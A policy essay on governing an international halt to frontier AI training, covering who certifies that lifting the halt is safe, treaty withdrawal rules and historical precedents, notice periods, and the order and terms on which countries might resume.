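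The experts would also have to examine the models. METR and Redwood Research had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed weaknesses they had found. Before ending a halt, governments would want outsiders to run the tests themselves, but neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's citizens examine its most advanced systems. Mixed teams could agree on the tests, run them inside each developer's secure rooms, and take out only the results. If a developer or government refused access, the body should be unable to make a favourable finding, so that refusing could not help anyone end the halt.

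### Could an existing body do it?

No existing body has the authority to end a halt, and the leading candidates have quite different jobs.

| Body | Who chooses its members or staff | What its founding mandate allows |
|---|---|---|
| British and American AI institutes | Their own governments | Testing models, largely by agreement with companies |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair, advised by a panel that governments nominate | Summarising the evidence, without recommending policy |
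| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Yearly reports on civilian AI that do not prescribe policy |

The national institutes have the most practical experience, since the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested leading models before release. But both are part of government departments, and in 2025 their governments removed "safety" from their names and gave them a stronger focus on national security. A government with that much control could also press its institute for a particular finding. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the word of the other's agency that training was safe.

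The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together around 100 experts and is a credible account of the state of the science. However, it reviews existing research and gives its experts no laboratory or right of access to models. It can also report disagreements without settling them, which would not be possible if governments needed a yes or no on ending a halt.

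The UN panel has the widest political backing. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its first members in February 2026 over American objections. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel cannot consider military uses of AI, which would be among the main concerns of any government voting on whether to end a halt. It is also unlikely to gain access to American laboratories, since the United States opposed it at its creation.

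A new body could combine an appointment process that many countries accept, like the UN's, with testers trained in the national institutes. Building it would take years, so governments would have to start when the halt began. If the treaty required a finding from this body to end the halt, the halt would continue at least until the body was working.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even perfect experts could not say how much risk the world should accept. A government whose people are poor or ill may accept more risk to get new medicines and economic growth than one whose people are healthy and well off. This is a political choice, and critics of delegation can fairly argue that experts have no special right to make it.

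Governments could set a limit on risk and have experts judge only whether the risk is below it. Regulators of other hazards already work this way. British safety guidance, for example, treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. Governments might want a much lower limit for AI, because a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and nobody would be left to recover.

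Even a factual finding about risk can involve a value judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An expert who thinks the risk is probably one in 100,000, but could be one in 50, has to decide whether to call that safe. The treaty can leave less of this choice to the experts by setting how sure they must be, as well as the risk limit. For example, it might require nine of the body's 11 members to conclude that the risk is below the limit even on pessimistic assumptions that the governments had approved.

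Requiring the experts to make a finding fits this division of labour better than letting them make the final decision. Governments could vote to lift the halt only after the experts had certified that the risk of catastrophe was below the limit. In that vote, they could weigh jobs, military balance and anything else they had agreed could count. Governments that could not get a favourable finding might try to raise the limit instead, so changing the limit should take at least as many votes as lifting the halt.

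## Can a state leave the halt on its own by withdrawing?

Rules for lifting a halt, whether governments vote or experts decide, bind only the states that stay in the agreement. Suppose a council needs 11 of its 15 votes to lift the halt, and a country with a leading AI industry can get only six. If the treaty lets any party leave on four months' notice, that country can give notice the next day and start training four months later. A state that can train frontier AI alone therefore effectively needs only its own vote. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in much the same way after losing a vote there in 2018.

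The threat of leaving can also change how others vote. Governments that think training is still dangerous may agree to lift the halt if they expect the leading state to leave anyway, because a joint decision might at least keep the inspections. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to put pressure on their members, and rejoined later.

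### What the law allows

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies the same rule to leaving a treaty as to ending one. A state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with every other party's consent. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. It must then give at least 12 months' notice.

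The lawyers who prepared the Convention disagreed about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. Helfer reports that one of them, Sir Humphrey Waldock, would have let states leave alliances and most trade treaties but not disarmament treaties. A halt resembles disarmament, so a halt treaty with no withdrawal clause might bind its members indefinitely.

North Korea tested these rules in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave. The UN Secretary-General said North Korea needed every other party's consent, and Denmark refused. North Korea then apparently accepted that it was still a party, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report. But filing a report is much easier for a government than giving up advanced AI.

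Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely case under a halt is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A member would have trouble winning that argument, since the negotiators would almost certainly have foreseen the danger. The International Court of Justice has also applied the article strictly. In 1997 the court rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a 1977 treaty on Danube dams, even though communism had collapsed in the meantime.

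These default rules are not a secure basis for a halt. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, and Helfer notes that it is unsettled whether Article 56 binds states that haven't joined. The halt treaty should therefore have its own withdrawal rule.

Arms-control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state generally has to explain its reasons but judges for itself whether they are good enough. A government that lost a vote on lifting the halt could therefore withdraw by citing a rival's suspected cheating. The treaty could specify that losing a vote is not an extraordinary event, but this would mainly make the government give a different reason for leaving.

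A state that gives notice of withdrawal must meet its obligations until the notice period ends, and it remains responsible afterward for any earlier breach. The state can revoke its notice before it takes effect.

Most treaties allow withdrawal. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements, though more than half of the security agreements had none. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found them in 70% of another sample. About 6% of the agreements in that second sample had no withdrawal clause, no end date and no escape clause (a right to suspend obligations temporarily).

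States seldom use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and 96.5% of the treaties had never lost a member this way. These figures may be a poor guide to whether states would leave a halt, because few of those treaties kept a state from something as valuable as frontier AI.

### Four treaties that states left

| Treaty | State | Notice required | Notice given | Took effect |
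|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan | Two years | December 1934 | End of 1936, for all parties |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | Three months | March 1993, then January 2003 | Suspended in 1993; disputed since 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States | Six months | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| Landmine ban | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Six months | June 2025 | December 2025 |
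| Landmine ban | Finland | Six months | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Landmine ban | Poland | Six months | August 2025 | February 2026 |

Japan left the naval treaty because it allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan's naval designers had begun work on a new class of battleship shortly before Japan gave notice, and construction of the first ship started in 1937. The two years' notice delayed construction but did not stop Japan from preparing for it. Each ship was more than 60,000 tons, almost twice the treaty's limit. Britain, the United States and France tried to keep some limits among themselves, but raised them in 1938 in response to Japan.

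North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. The notice led to talks with the United States, and North Korea suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal froze the country's plutonium production until late 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. Finke reports that North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the nuclear inspectorate.

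Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions that month. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. A halt treaty should at least require a state that suspends its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

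The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lawfully and with little immediate harm to itself. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and President George W. Bush said it prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states. Because the treaty had only two parties, the American withdrawal ended it for both. Work on interceptor silos in Alaska began within days. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and said it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear missile reduction agreement that had never taken effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal, so some of the harm may have come much later.

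The five countries that left the landmine ban all border Russia, which never joined it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they wanted the option of mining their borders. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving together in March 2025, and Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. By July, Finnish and Lithuanian officials were planning to produce mines. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

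Under an unusual rule in the landmine ban, a state that is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice of withdrawal ends stays bound until the conflict is over. A Russian attack during those months would have kept the five countries bound when they most wanted mines, which gave them a reason to leave in peacetime. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several parties objected. Russia had similarly suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023.

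A wartime rule would be useful in a halt because a government at war would be strongly tempted to train AI for military use. But Ukraine's response suggests that a state fighting for survival may stop complying whatever the treaty allows. The rule could also lead a government that expects a war to leave the halt before the war starts.

### Twelve months or four?

The MIRI agreement would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. In that time, the state must move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory and into approved control, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the other members may still act against it if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres. Article XV of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses almost the same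 wording.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. They want strong barriers because a state that left to build superintelligence might prompt others to follow. Under their clause, a state may leave the agreement but may not resume frontier training, so a government that loses a vote gains little by withdrawing.

*Article I* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would also allow only members to own or operate chips that could contribute to superintelligence. A country that left would therefore lose computing power it used for ordinary purposes. The drafters also worried that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave, so *Article VI* restricts sales of chipmaking machines more than sales of chips, which last only a few years.

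Finke recommends four months' notice and does not ask the departing state to give anything up. He imagines that a previously lagging state outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction he found took about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre would take 12. If the treaty required four months' notice, a member that reacted at once could resume training at about the time the outsider's data centre was ready. If it required 12 months, the outsider might have eight months in which no member could lawfully respond alone. In that time it could complete about ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP using 100,000 H100s, as in the earlier example.

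Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Finke notes that faster construction would call for an even shorter period, and that reliable monitoring of chips outside the treaty would weaken his argument.

The two proposals differ mainly because they assume different threats. Finke worries that an outsider will overtake members bound by the halt, and he assumes that little besides reputation makes members comply. If so, harsh exit terms might lead a state to cheat instead of leaving openly. Scher and colleagues worry about departing members, and they expect governments to be frightened enough of superintelligence to keep chips away from outsiders and, if necessary, use force.

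If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. His position would then be formally stricter than MIRI's, although his halt would still last only five years. He bases his case for omitting the clause partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty ruled out withdrawal only for a minimum term, so it is better evidence for setting a minimum term than for allowing no withdrawal at all.

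### One of the two leaders gives notice

The notice period matters most when one of two leading states wants to leave. Suppose states A and B each have 100,000 H100s in monitored buildings, the halt bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and either state may leave on four months' notice and keep its chips. State A gives notice first.

| Time since A's notice | What A may lawfully do | What B must decide |
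|---|---|---|
| First day | Prepare, but not exceed the threshold | Give notice now to be free on the same day as A |
| Months 1 to 3 | Build data centres, hire staff and prepare data; inspections continue | Each month's wait gives A another month's lead |
| Month 4 | Begin a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | B may begin too, but only if it gave notice on the first day |
| Late in month 5 | Use the finished model and train larger ones | B may be just starting, if it gave notice a month after A |
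| Month 8 | Continue, having had time for five such runs | B may begin, if it waited to see A start |

A treaty that restricts research as well as training might also prohibit some of A's preparations.

A longer notice period does not give B longer to decide. If B gives notice three months after A, it is free of the halt three months after A, whether the period is four months or 12. A longer period also puts B further behind if it waits to see whether A really starts training before giving notice. With 12 months' notice, B would be a year behind, long enough for A to complete 15 such runs.

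B's safest response is therefore probably to give notice on the same day and revoke it if A stays. A longer notice period would then give the two governments more time to negotiate, as North Korea and the United States did in 1993. But two withdrawals would be harder to stop than one, because companies in both countries would be hiring and building for a restart, and each government might wait for the other to revoke first.

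The naval treaty avoided this problem because Japan's notice released every party on the same date. A halt treaty could similarly free B on the day A's withdrawal took effect, unless B chose to stay. B could then wait until the fourth month to decide without falling behind. The drawback is that A's exit would legally end the halt for both leaders, though B would probably leave anyway if A began training.

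Under the MIRI agreement, B would instead watch whether A was giving up its chips. If A was, B would have little reason to withdraw too. But the draft sets a deadline only for giving up all the chips, so A could still have most of them after 11 months and claim to be on schedule. If A had to hand over or disable a quarter of its chips every three months, B could see much sooner whether A meant to comply.

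There is another gap if A is the United States or China, because each would keep its veto on the two-member council during its notice period. A could refuse to approve any destination for its chips, or block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The treaty should suspend a state's vote on matters concerning its own departure. Otherwise B could rely only on the agreement's provision for protective action, which doesn't need the council's prior approval. Sabotaging or bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so B might not dare to do it, and A might count on that.

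### Does an easy exit help or hurt?

The case for an easy exit is that more states will join if they can leave. Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance for governments that can't be sure how an agreement will turn out. He says it can also encourage them to accept deeper commitments, and to leave openly instead of cheating in secret. Peacock's *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites earlier theorists who expected exit clauses to reduce free-riding, especially when the notice period is long.

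The case against allowing unilateral withdrawal is that the most optimistic state can decide for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. Helfer points out that states have less reason to invest in complying if they expect their partners to leave. Under a halt, a government might hesitate to shut down its chip factories if its rival could resume training in four months.

A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates the tradeoff between the two arguments. Suppose an easy exit gives an 80% chance that both leading states join, but each then has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both join and stay for ten years is about 29%. If a harder exit cuts the yearly chance of leaving to 2%, it does better as long as the chance that both join stays above 43%. The calculation ignores any benefit from a halt that lasts only five or eight years, but it suggests that negotiators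 could accept a considerably lower chance of both states joining in return for a much more durable agreement.

Some treaties combine a right to leave with a long delay. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice, as Huikuri (2023) describes. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit did not take effect until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the United States rejoined within months under his successor. A similar delay could keep one American administration from ending a halt on its own, but it would do less to restrain China because its leadership seldom changes.

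Duties can also continue after a state leaves. Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. A halt agreement could require inspections and chip tracking to continue for several years after an exit, so the remaining members would know what the departed state was training. An exit clause like the Antarctic one, which allows withdrawal only after a change backed by a majority has been blocked, would prevent a single state from leaving because it alone thought development was safe, but it might deter governments from joining. Some proposals would instead give governments shared technical control over chips, so that a departing state could not use them for training without the others' agreement.

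A long notice period would still leave the members exposed to the outsider Finke describes. If the treaty had an emergency procedure, they could respond by voting quickly to raise the threshold together. Four months' notice would then mainly help a state that had failed to convince the others that the danger was real.

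## Must all countries resume at the same time?

A state that withdraws from a halt restarts alone. Members that vote to lift the halt could also let some countries resume before others (staggered resumption). They might do this because some countries have better safeguards or those that are behind want to catch up. The main drafts do not appear to set an order, so governments would have to choose one. The table compares five possibilities, with the United States as the leader and China as its nearest follower.

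| Sequence | Who gains most | Who would probably vote for it | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | The United States, which keeps its lead | The United States, and China if it would otherwise have to wait | Safeguards in every country |
| Certified countries first | Countries with well-funded safety testing | Countries that expect to pass early | That all face the same tests, and that those waiting do not train abroad |
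| Leader first | The United States | The United States and allies that buy its models | That the others stay halted and cannot copy the new models |
| Followers first | China, and countries further behind | China and many smaller states | That followers stop at an agreed level and the leader is not training in secret |
| One joint project first | Countries with no programme of their own | Middle powers, and any leader that fears being overtaken | That national programmes stay halted and the project keeps to its limits |

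If all countries must resume together, they have to wait for the slowest. Suppose ten countries each have an 80% chance, independently, of having working safeguards by a given date. The chance that all ten are ready is 11%. If certified countries could start alone, eight on average would begin on time, but the other two would share the danger without being allowed to train.

### What a six-month head start is worth

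The value of an early start depends on how far apart the countries are when they resume. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead. Epoch AI likewise found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates are similar. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on cyber tasks alone, the best openly available model, China's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could grow to nine months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports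 a much smaller difference, but it compares scores on one benchmark (81.1 against 83.4), which do not convert directly into months.

Suppose the United States still leads China by seven months when the halt ends, and both countries then progress at the old rate. If they start on the same day, the gap stays at seven months. If the United States starts six months earlier, the gap grows to 13 months, and if China starts six months earlier, it shrinks to one. If the gap were four months instead of seven, the same early start would put China two months ahead.

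Progress might be faster after a halt, because companies would have more chips and AI systems might do more of the research. The next table shows the gap between the two countries on the day the second one resumes, in months of progress at the pre-halt rate.

| Who starts first | Progress at the old rate | Progress three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | United States 7 months ahead | United States 7 months ahead |
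| United States, by six months | United States 13 months ahead | United States 25 months ahead |
| China, by six months | United States 1 month ahead | China 11 months ahead |

If China resumed six months before the United States and progress were three times as fast as before the halt, China would make 18 months' worth of progress in that time, far more than the original US lead. Progress 17% faster than before the halt would be enough for China to overtake the United States.

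The advantage could also keep growing after both countries had resumed. If each country's rate of progress doubled every six months after it restarted, a country with a six-month head start would be ahead by about nine months of progress at the initial rate when the second country restarted. The lead would grow to 17 months of such progress six months after the second restart, and to 35 months a year after it.

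These calculations assume that both countries progress equally fast, which probably overstates China's speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American companies' compute advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies make up about half of this gap through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If China resumed first, it would have no new American models to copy. If that halved its rate of progress, its six-month head start would leave the United States four months ahead instead of one. If the United States resumed first and released its models, China could copy them and might close part of the 13-month gap.

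The gap might also change during the halt, as researchers changed jobs and secrets leaked. Governments would need to measure it again before choosing the order in which countries resume.

### Should followers be allowed to catch up?

The Washington Naval Treaty let the weaker powers resume first. It stopped nearly all battleship construction for about ten years and set dates for when each country could start replacing its old ships. France and Italy could start replacements in 1927 and 1929, while Britain, the United States and Japan had to wait until 1931. Each country's total tonnage stayed capped, so France and Italy could modernise their fleets but not overtake the leaders.

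France and Italy let both dates pass without laying down a battleship. In 1930 the five powers agreed to postpone the other replacements until after 1936, but let France and Italy keep their unused rights. France began the *Dunkerque* in December 1932 in response to a new class of German warship, and Italy began two larger battleships in October 1934. Letting France and Italy start early did no visible harm for years, but it then allowed a race between them, set off by Germany, which was outside the treaty.

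Governments could similarly let followers train up to the level the leader had reached before the halt. This is partly a matter of fairness, because a halt lets companies that have already trained large models keep selling them while barring latecomers from building their own. It would also be less dangerous for a follower to reproduce an existing model than for the leader to train a more capable one, though a second model with dangerous capabilities would still add to the risk of misuse.

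A limit on compute would not keep followers at that level. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and scores it at 147 on its capability index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November, scored 145 with less than a hundredth of the compute. If Chinese companies could use as much compute as Grok 4 took, they might train something considerably better. The treaty would therefore need to limit what followers' models could do, and inspectors would have to test those models before release.

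The security case against letting other countries catch up is that a country with a small lead can't be careful without losing it. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, who has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries. If catching up cut the American lead from seven months to one, a single six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would erase it. China could also use the models it trained while catching up for military purposes.

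But Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the leader may always ask for a larger lead, followers could wait indefinitely. China can also make a security case, since it would be the weaker side in a crisis with the United States. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. This weakens the case against letting China start a little earlier, though less so if progress after the halt is much faster.

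Countries further behind pose less of a threat if they resume early. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Letting such countries resume six months early would therefore do little to weaken the leaders' position, unless American or Chinese companies moved their training there.

### Later deadlines under the Montreal Protocol

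The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries more freedom, though it was imposing restrictions rather than lifting them. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, 14 years longer than developed ones. To qualify for the later deadlines, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Richer countries paid for a fund that has spent billions of dollars since the early 1990s helping developing countries switch to substitutes. The approach worked, and both groups ended nearly all their reported use of CFCs.

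The different deadlines caused some leakage. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tons of CFCs from countries that could still make them into the United States, where new supplies had become scarce and expensive. Developing countries also had to freeze their use in 1999 at their average level for 1995 to 1997, so a country that used more in those three years could keep using more afterwards.

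If some countries resumed AI development before others, those still waiting would ask for compensation. The states that resumed could give them cheap access to new models, computing power for medical research or a share of the revenue. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn in Mint that even a pause that applied to everyone could turn the developers of today's frontier models into privileged monopolists unless regulation prevented it. If one country could train new models while the others waited, its companies would be in an even stronger position. Revenue sharing would compensate the others for lost income but not for a loss of military security, so it would probably satisfy Brazil more easily than China.

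### Will governments accept each other's certificates?

If certified countries resume first, someone has to certify them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when each country decides for itself. Before the aircraft entered service, most foreign regulators had relied heavily on the American certificate, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, with China among the first and the United States among the last. Their approvals for it to fly again were spread over more than a year.

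| Regulator | Date of clearance |
|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 |
| Canada | January 2021 |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 |
| India | August 2021 |
| China | December 2021 (passenger flights resumed in January 2023) |

The United States, where the Boeing 737 MAX is made, was the first country to clear it to fly again. Canada and the European Union did their own reviews and added conditions, such as how pilots could silence a false stall warning. China took a year longer than the United States, and some observers suspected that trade disputes had contributed to the delay. Outsiders find it hard to tell technical review from political bargaining, and governments would have the same trouble with AI certificates.

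Separate decisions worked fairly well for aircraft because Europe could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace until it was satisfied that the plane was safe. It could not protect itself this way from a dangerous AI system trained in the United States. Governments would therefore have to accept each other's certificates before training began. They might agree on common tests and let foreign inspectors observe the testing, so that a certificate did not rest only on the word of a government whose companies wanted to resume.

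### Leakage from open countries to closed ones

The ivory trade is a disputed example of what happens when a ban ends for only some countries. The parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international commercial trade in African elephant ivory from January 1990. In 1997 they moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe, whose herds were in better condition, to a less strict list, and added South Africa's in 2000. The first three countries sold about 50 tons of stockpiled ivory to Japan in 1999. In late 2008 all four sold about 102 tons to China and Japan for roughly $15 million.

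Opponents feared that legal ivory would help poachers elsewhere sell theirs, since a buyer can't easily tell where a carved tusk came from. Supporters expected the legal supply to undercut smugglers and raise money for conservation. In 2016 Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar estimated that illegal killing of elephants had jumped by about two-thirds after the 2008 sale. Critics replied that the result depended on how they had combined data from different sites, and that growing demand in China could explain the rise. The question remains unsettled, partly because there was only one sale of that size to study, and CITES members have not approved another.

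A company in a country still under the halt could similarly train a model in secret and claim to have licensed it from a developer in a country that had resumed. Inspectors could check for this if developers had to register every new model before exporting it.

Models can also leak through distillation. ChinaTalk describes a campaign attributed to Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, though Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data taken this way by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Distillation can take much less compute than training the original model, so some of it might fall below the halt's compute threshold.

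A third route is to rent chips abroad. Chinese companies have used data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, delayed releases after the United States tightened its rules. Inspectors would therefore need to know who was using each data centre in the countries that had resumed, as well as where its chips were.

Leakage could make the halt stricter for the countries still under it. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a halt can let people keep using existing models because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone created a model that was, inspectors would also have to monitor its use, by detecting forbidden work or checking that chips ran only approved models. This monitoring would have to cover even small groups of chips capable of running the model. If the first country to resume created such a model and it leaked,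 the countries still waiting would face more inspections.

### Whose baseline?

Negotiators might let every country resume gradually, with each allowed a percentage of its former compute. They would then have to agree on which year's compute to use as the baseline. OPEC+, a group of oil-exporting countries, had this problem when it reversed production cuts made during the COVID-19 pandemic. It calculated most members' cuts from their output in October 2018. The United Arab Emirates had a baseline of about 3.2 million barrels a day but had since raised its capacity to about 4 million, so it had to leave more of its capacity idle than most members did.

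In July 2021 the other OPEC+ members wanted to raise oil output and extend their agreement limiting production. The Emirates refused to extend it without a baseline of about 3.8 million barrels a day, and talks collapsed on 5 July. On 18 July the group agreed to raise output by 400,000 barrels a day each month and to increase the Emirati baseline to 3.5 million starting in May 2022. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait also got higher baselines. The five increases totalled about 1.6 million barrels a day, of which the Emirates received only a fifth.

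A similar dispute arose during the naval treaty negotiations. The first American proposal would have made Japan scrap the battleship *Mutsu* on the grounds that it was unfinished, but Japan insisted that the ship was complete. Japan kept it, and in return the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. In both cases, once one country had won an exception, others wanted a larger allowance too.

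An AI baseline would go out of date as quickly as fixed voting weights. Countries that had built many data centres during the halt would want a recent baseline, while those that had built few would want an older one. Governments could avoid this dispute by setting the same training threshold for every country, but that would favour countries with enough chips to run many training jobs at once.

### One joint project first

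Governments could also keep national programmes halted and let one jointly supervised project begin. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as a condition for lifting the halt. This project might start before anyone else resumed, although it would need an amendment to work towards superintelligence. They doubt that international supervision is enough, because nobody, including an international standards body, yet knows how to align advanced AI.

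The hardwired pause would allow less, since only its research preserves would have training chips. Scientists there could study how models learn or test safety methods without building a more capable system. The proposal assumes, as Holliday told Nautilus, that the United States and China will each pause only if they can verify that the other is pausing, so both would presumably want inspectors at every preserve.

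The larger a preserve, the faster a host country that seized it could train a powerful model. Fithian estimates in Nautilus that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A host with 10,000 chips of the same kind would need at least 40 to 60 months for the same run. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued for two years, the host could train a comparable model in roughly four to seven months. Governments would have to keep shrinking the preserve, or divide it among several countries so that none could seize all of it.

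Inspectors would also have to check the chips outside the preserves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that people could probably adapt some chips now sold for running models and use them for training. Manufacturers would need to make future chips much worse at training, which the paper estimates would take one to four years.

A joint project would remove the contest over who starts first, but the leading country would have to share what it knew. If Chinese researchers learned all the project's methods, most of the seven-month gap could disappear before national programmes resumed. The United States might therefore agree to share safety research but not methods for making models more capable, though the two are often hard to separate.

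Partners in a joint AI project may also fall out. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the United States during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation. Britain used what its scientists had learned to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A treaty for a joint AI project would need to settle beforehand who could keep the models and research if the partners split up.

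### Voting on the order

A vote among several sequences may have no clear winner. Suppose a council has three blocs of five governments each. The first, led by the United States, expects to be certified early. The second, led by China, fears that a biased certifier would keep it waiting. The third has no large AI companies and wants a joint project.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
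|---|---|---|---|
| American | Certified first | All together | Joint project |
| Chinese | All together | Joint project | Certified first |
| Others | Joint project | Certified first | All together |

Ten governments prefer "certified first" to "all together", ten prefer "all together" to a joint project, and ten prefer a joint project to "certified first". Condorcet described this kind of cycle too. If the council compares the options two at a time by simple majority, the chair can make any of the three options win by choosing which pair to vote on first. With a quota of 11, no option can defeat another.

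Even if all 15 governments would rather resume in any of these orders than stay halted, they might not agree on which one to use. Each bloc could reject the first proposal in the hope of getting a better one later, which would prolong the halt.

A council of only the United States and China would have fewer options. Each could veto a head start for the other, so unless one paid the other to wait, they would probably have to resume together or begin with a joint project. Other countries might prefer to resume in an order based on safety, but under the MIRI agreement they would have no vote on it.
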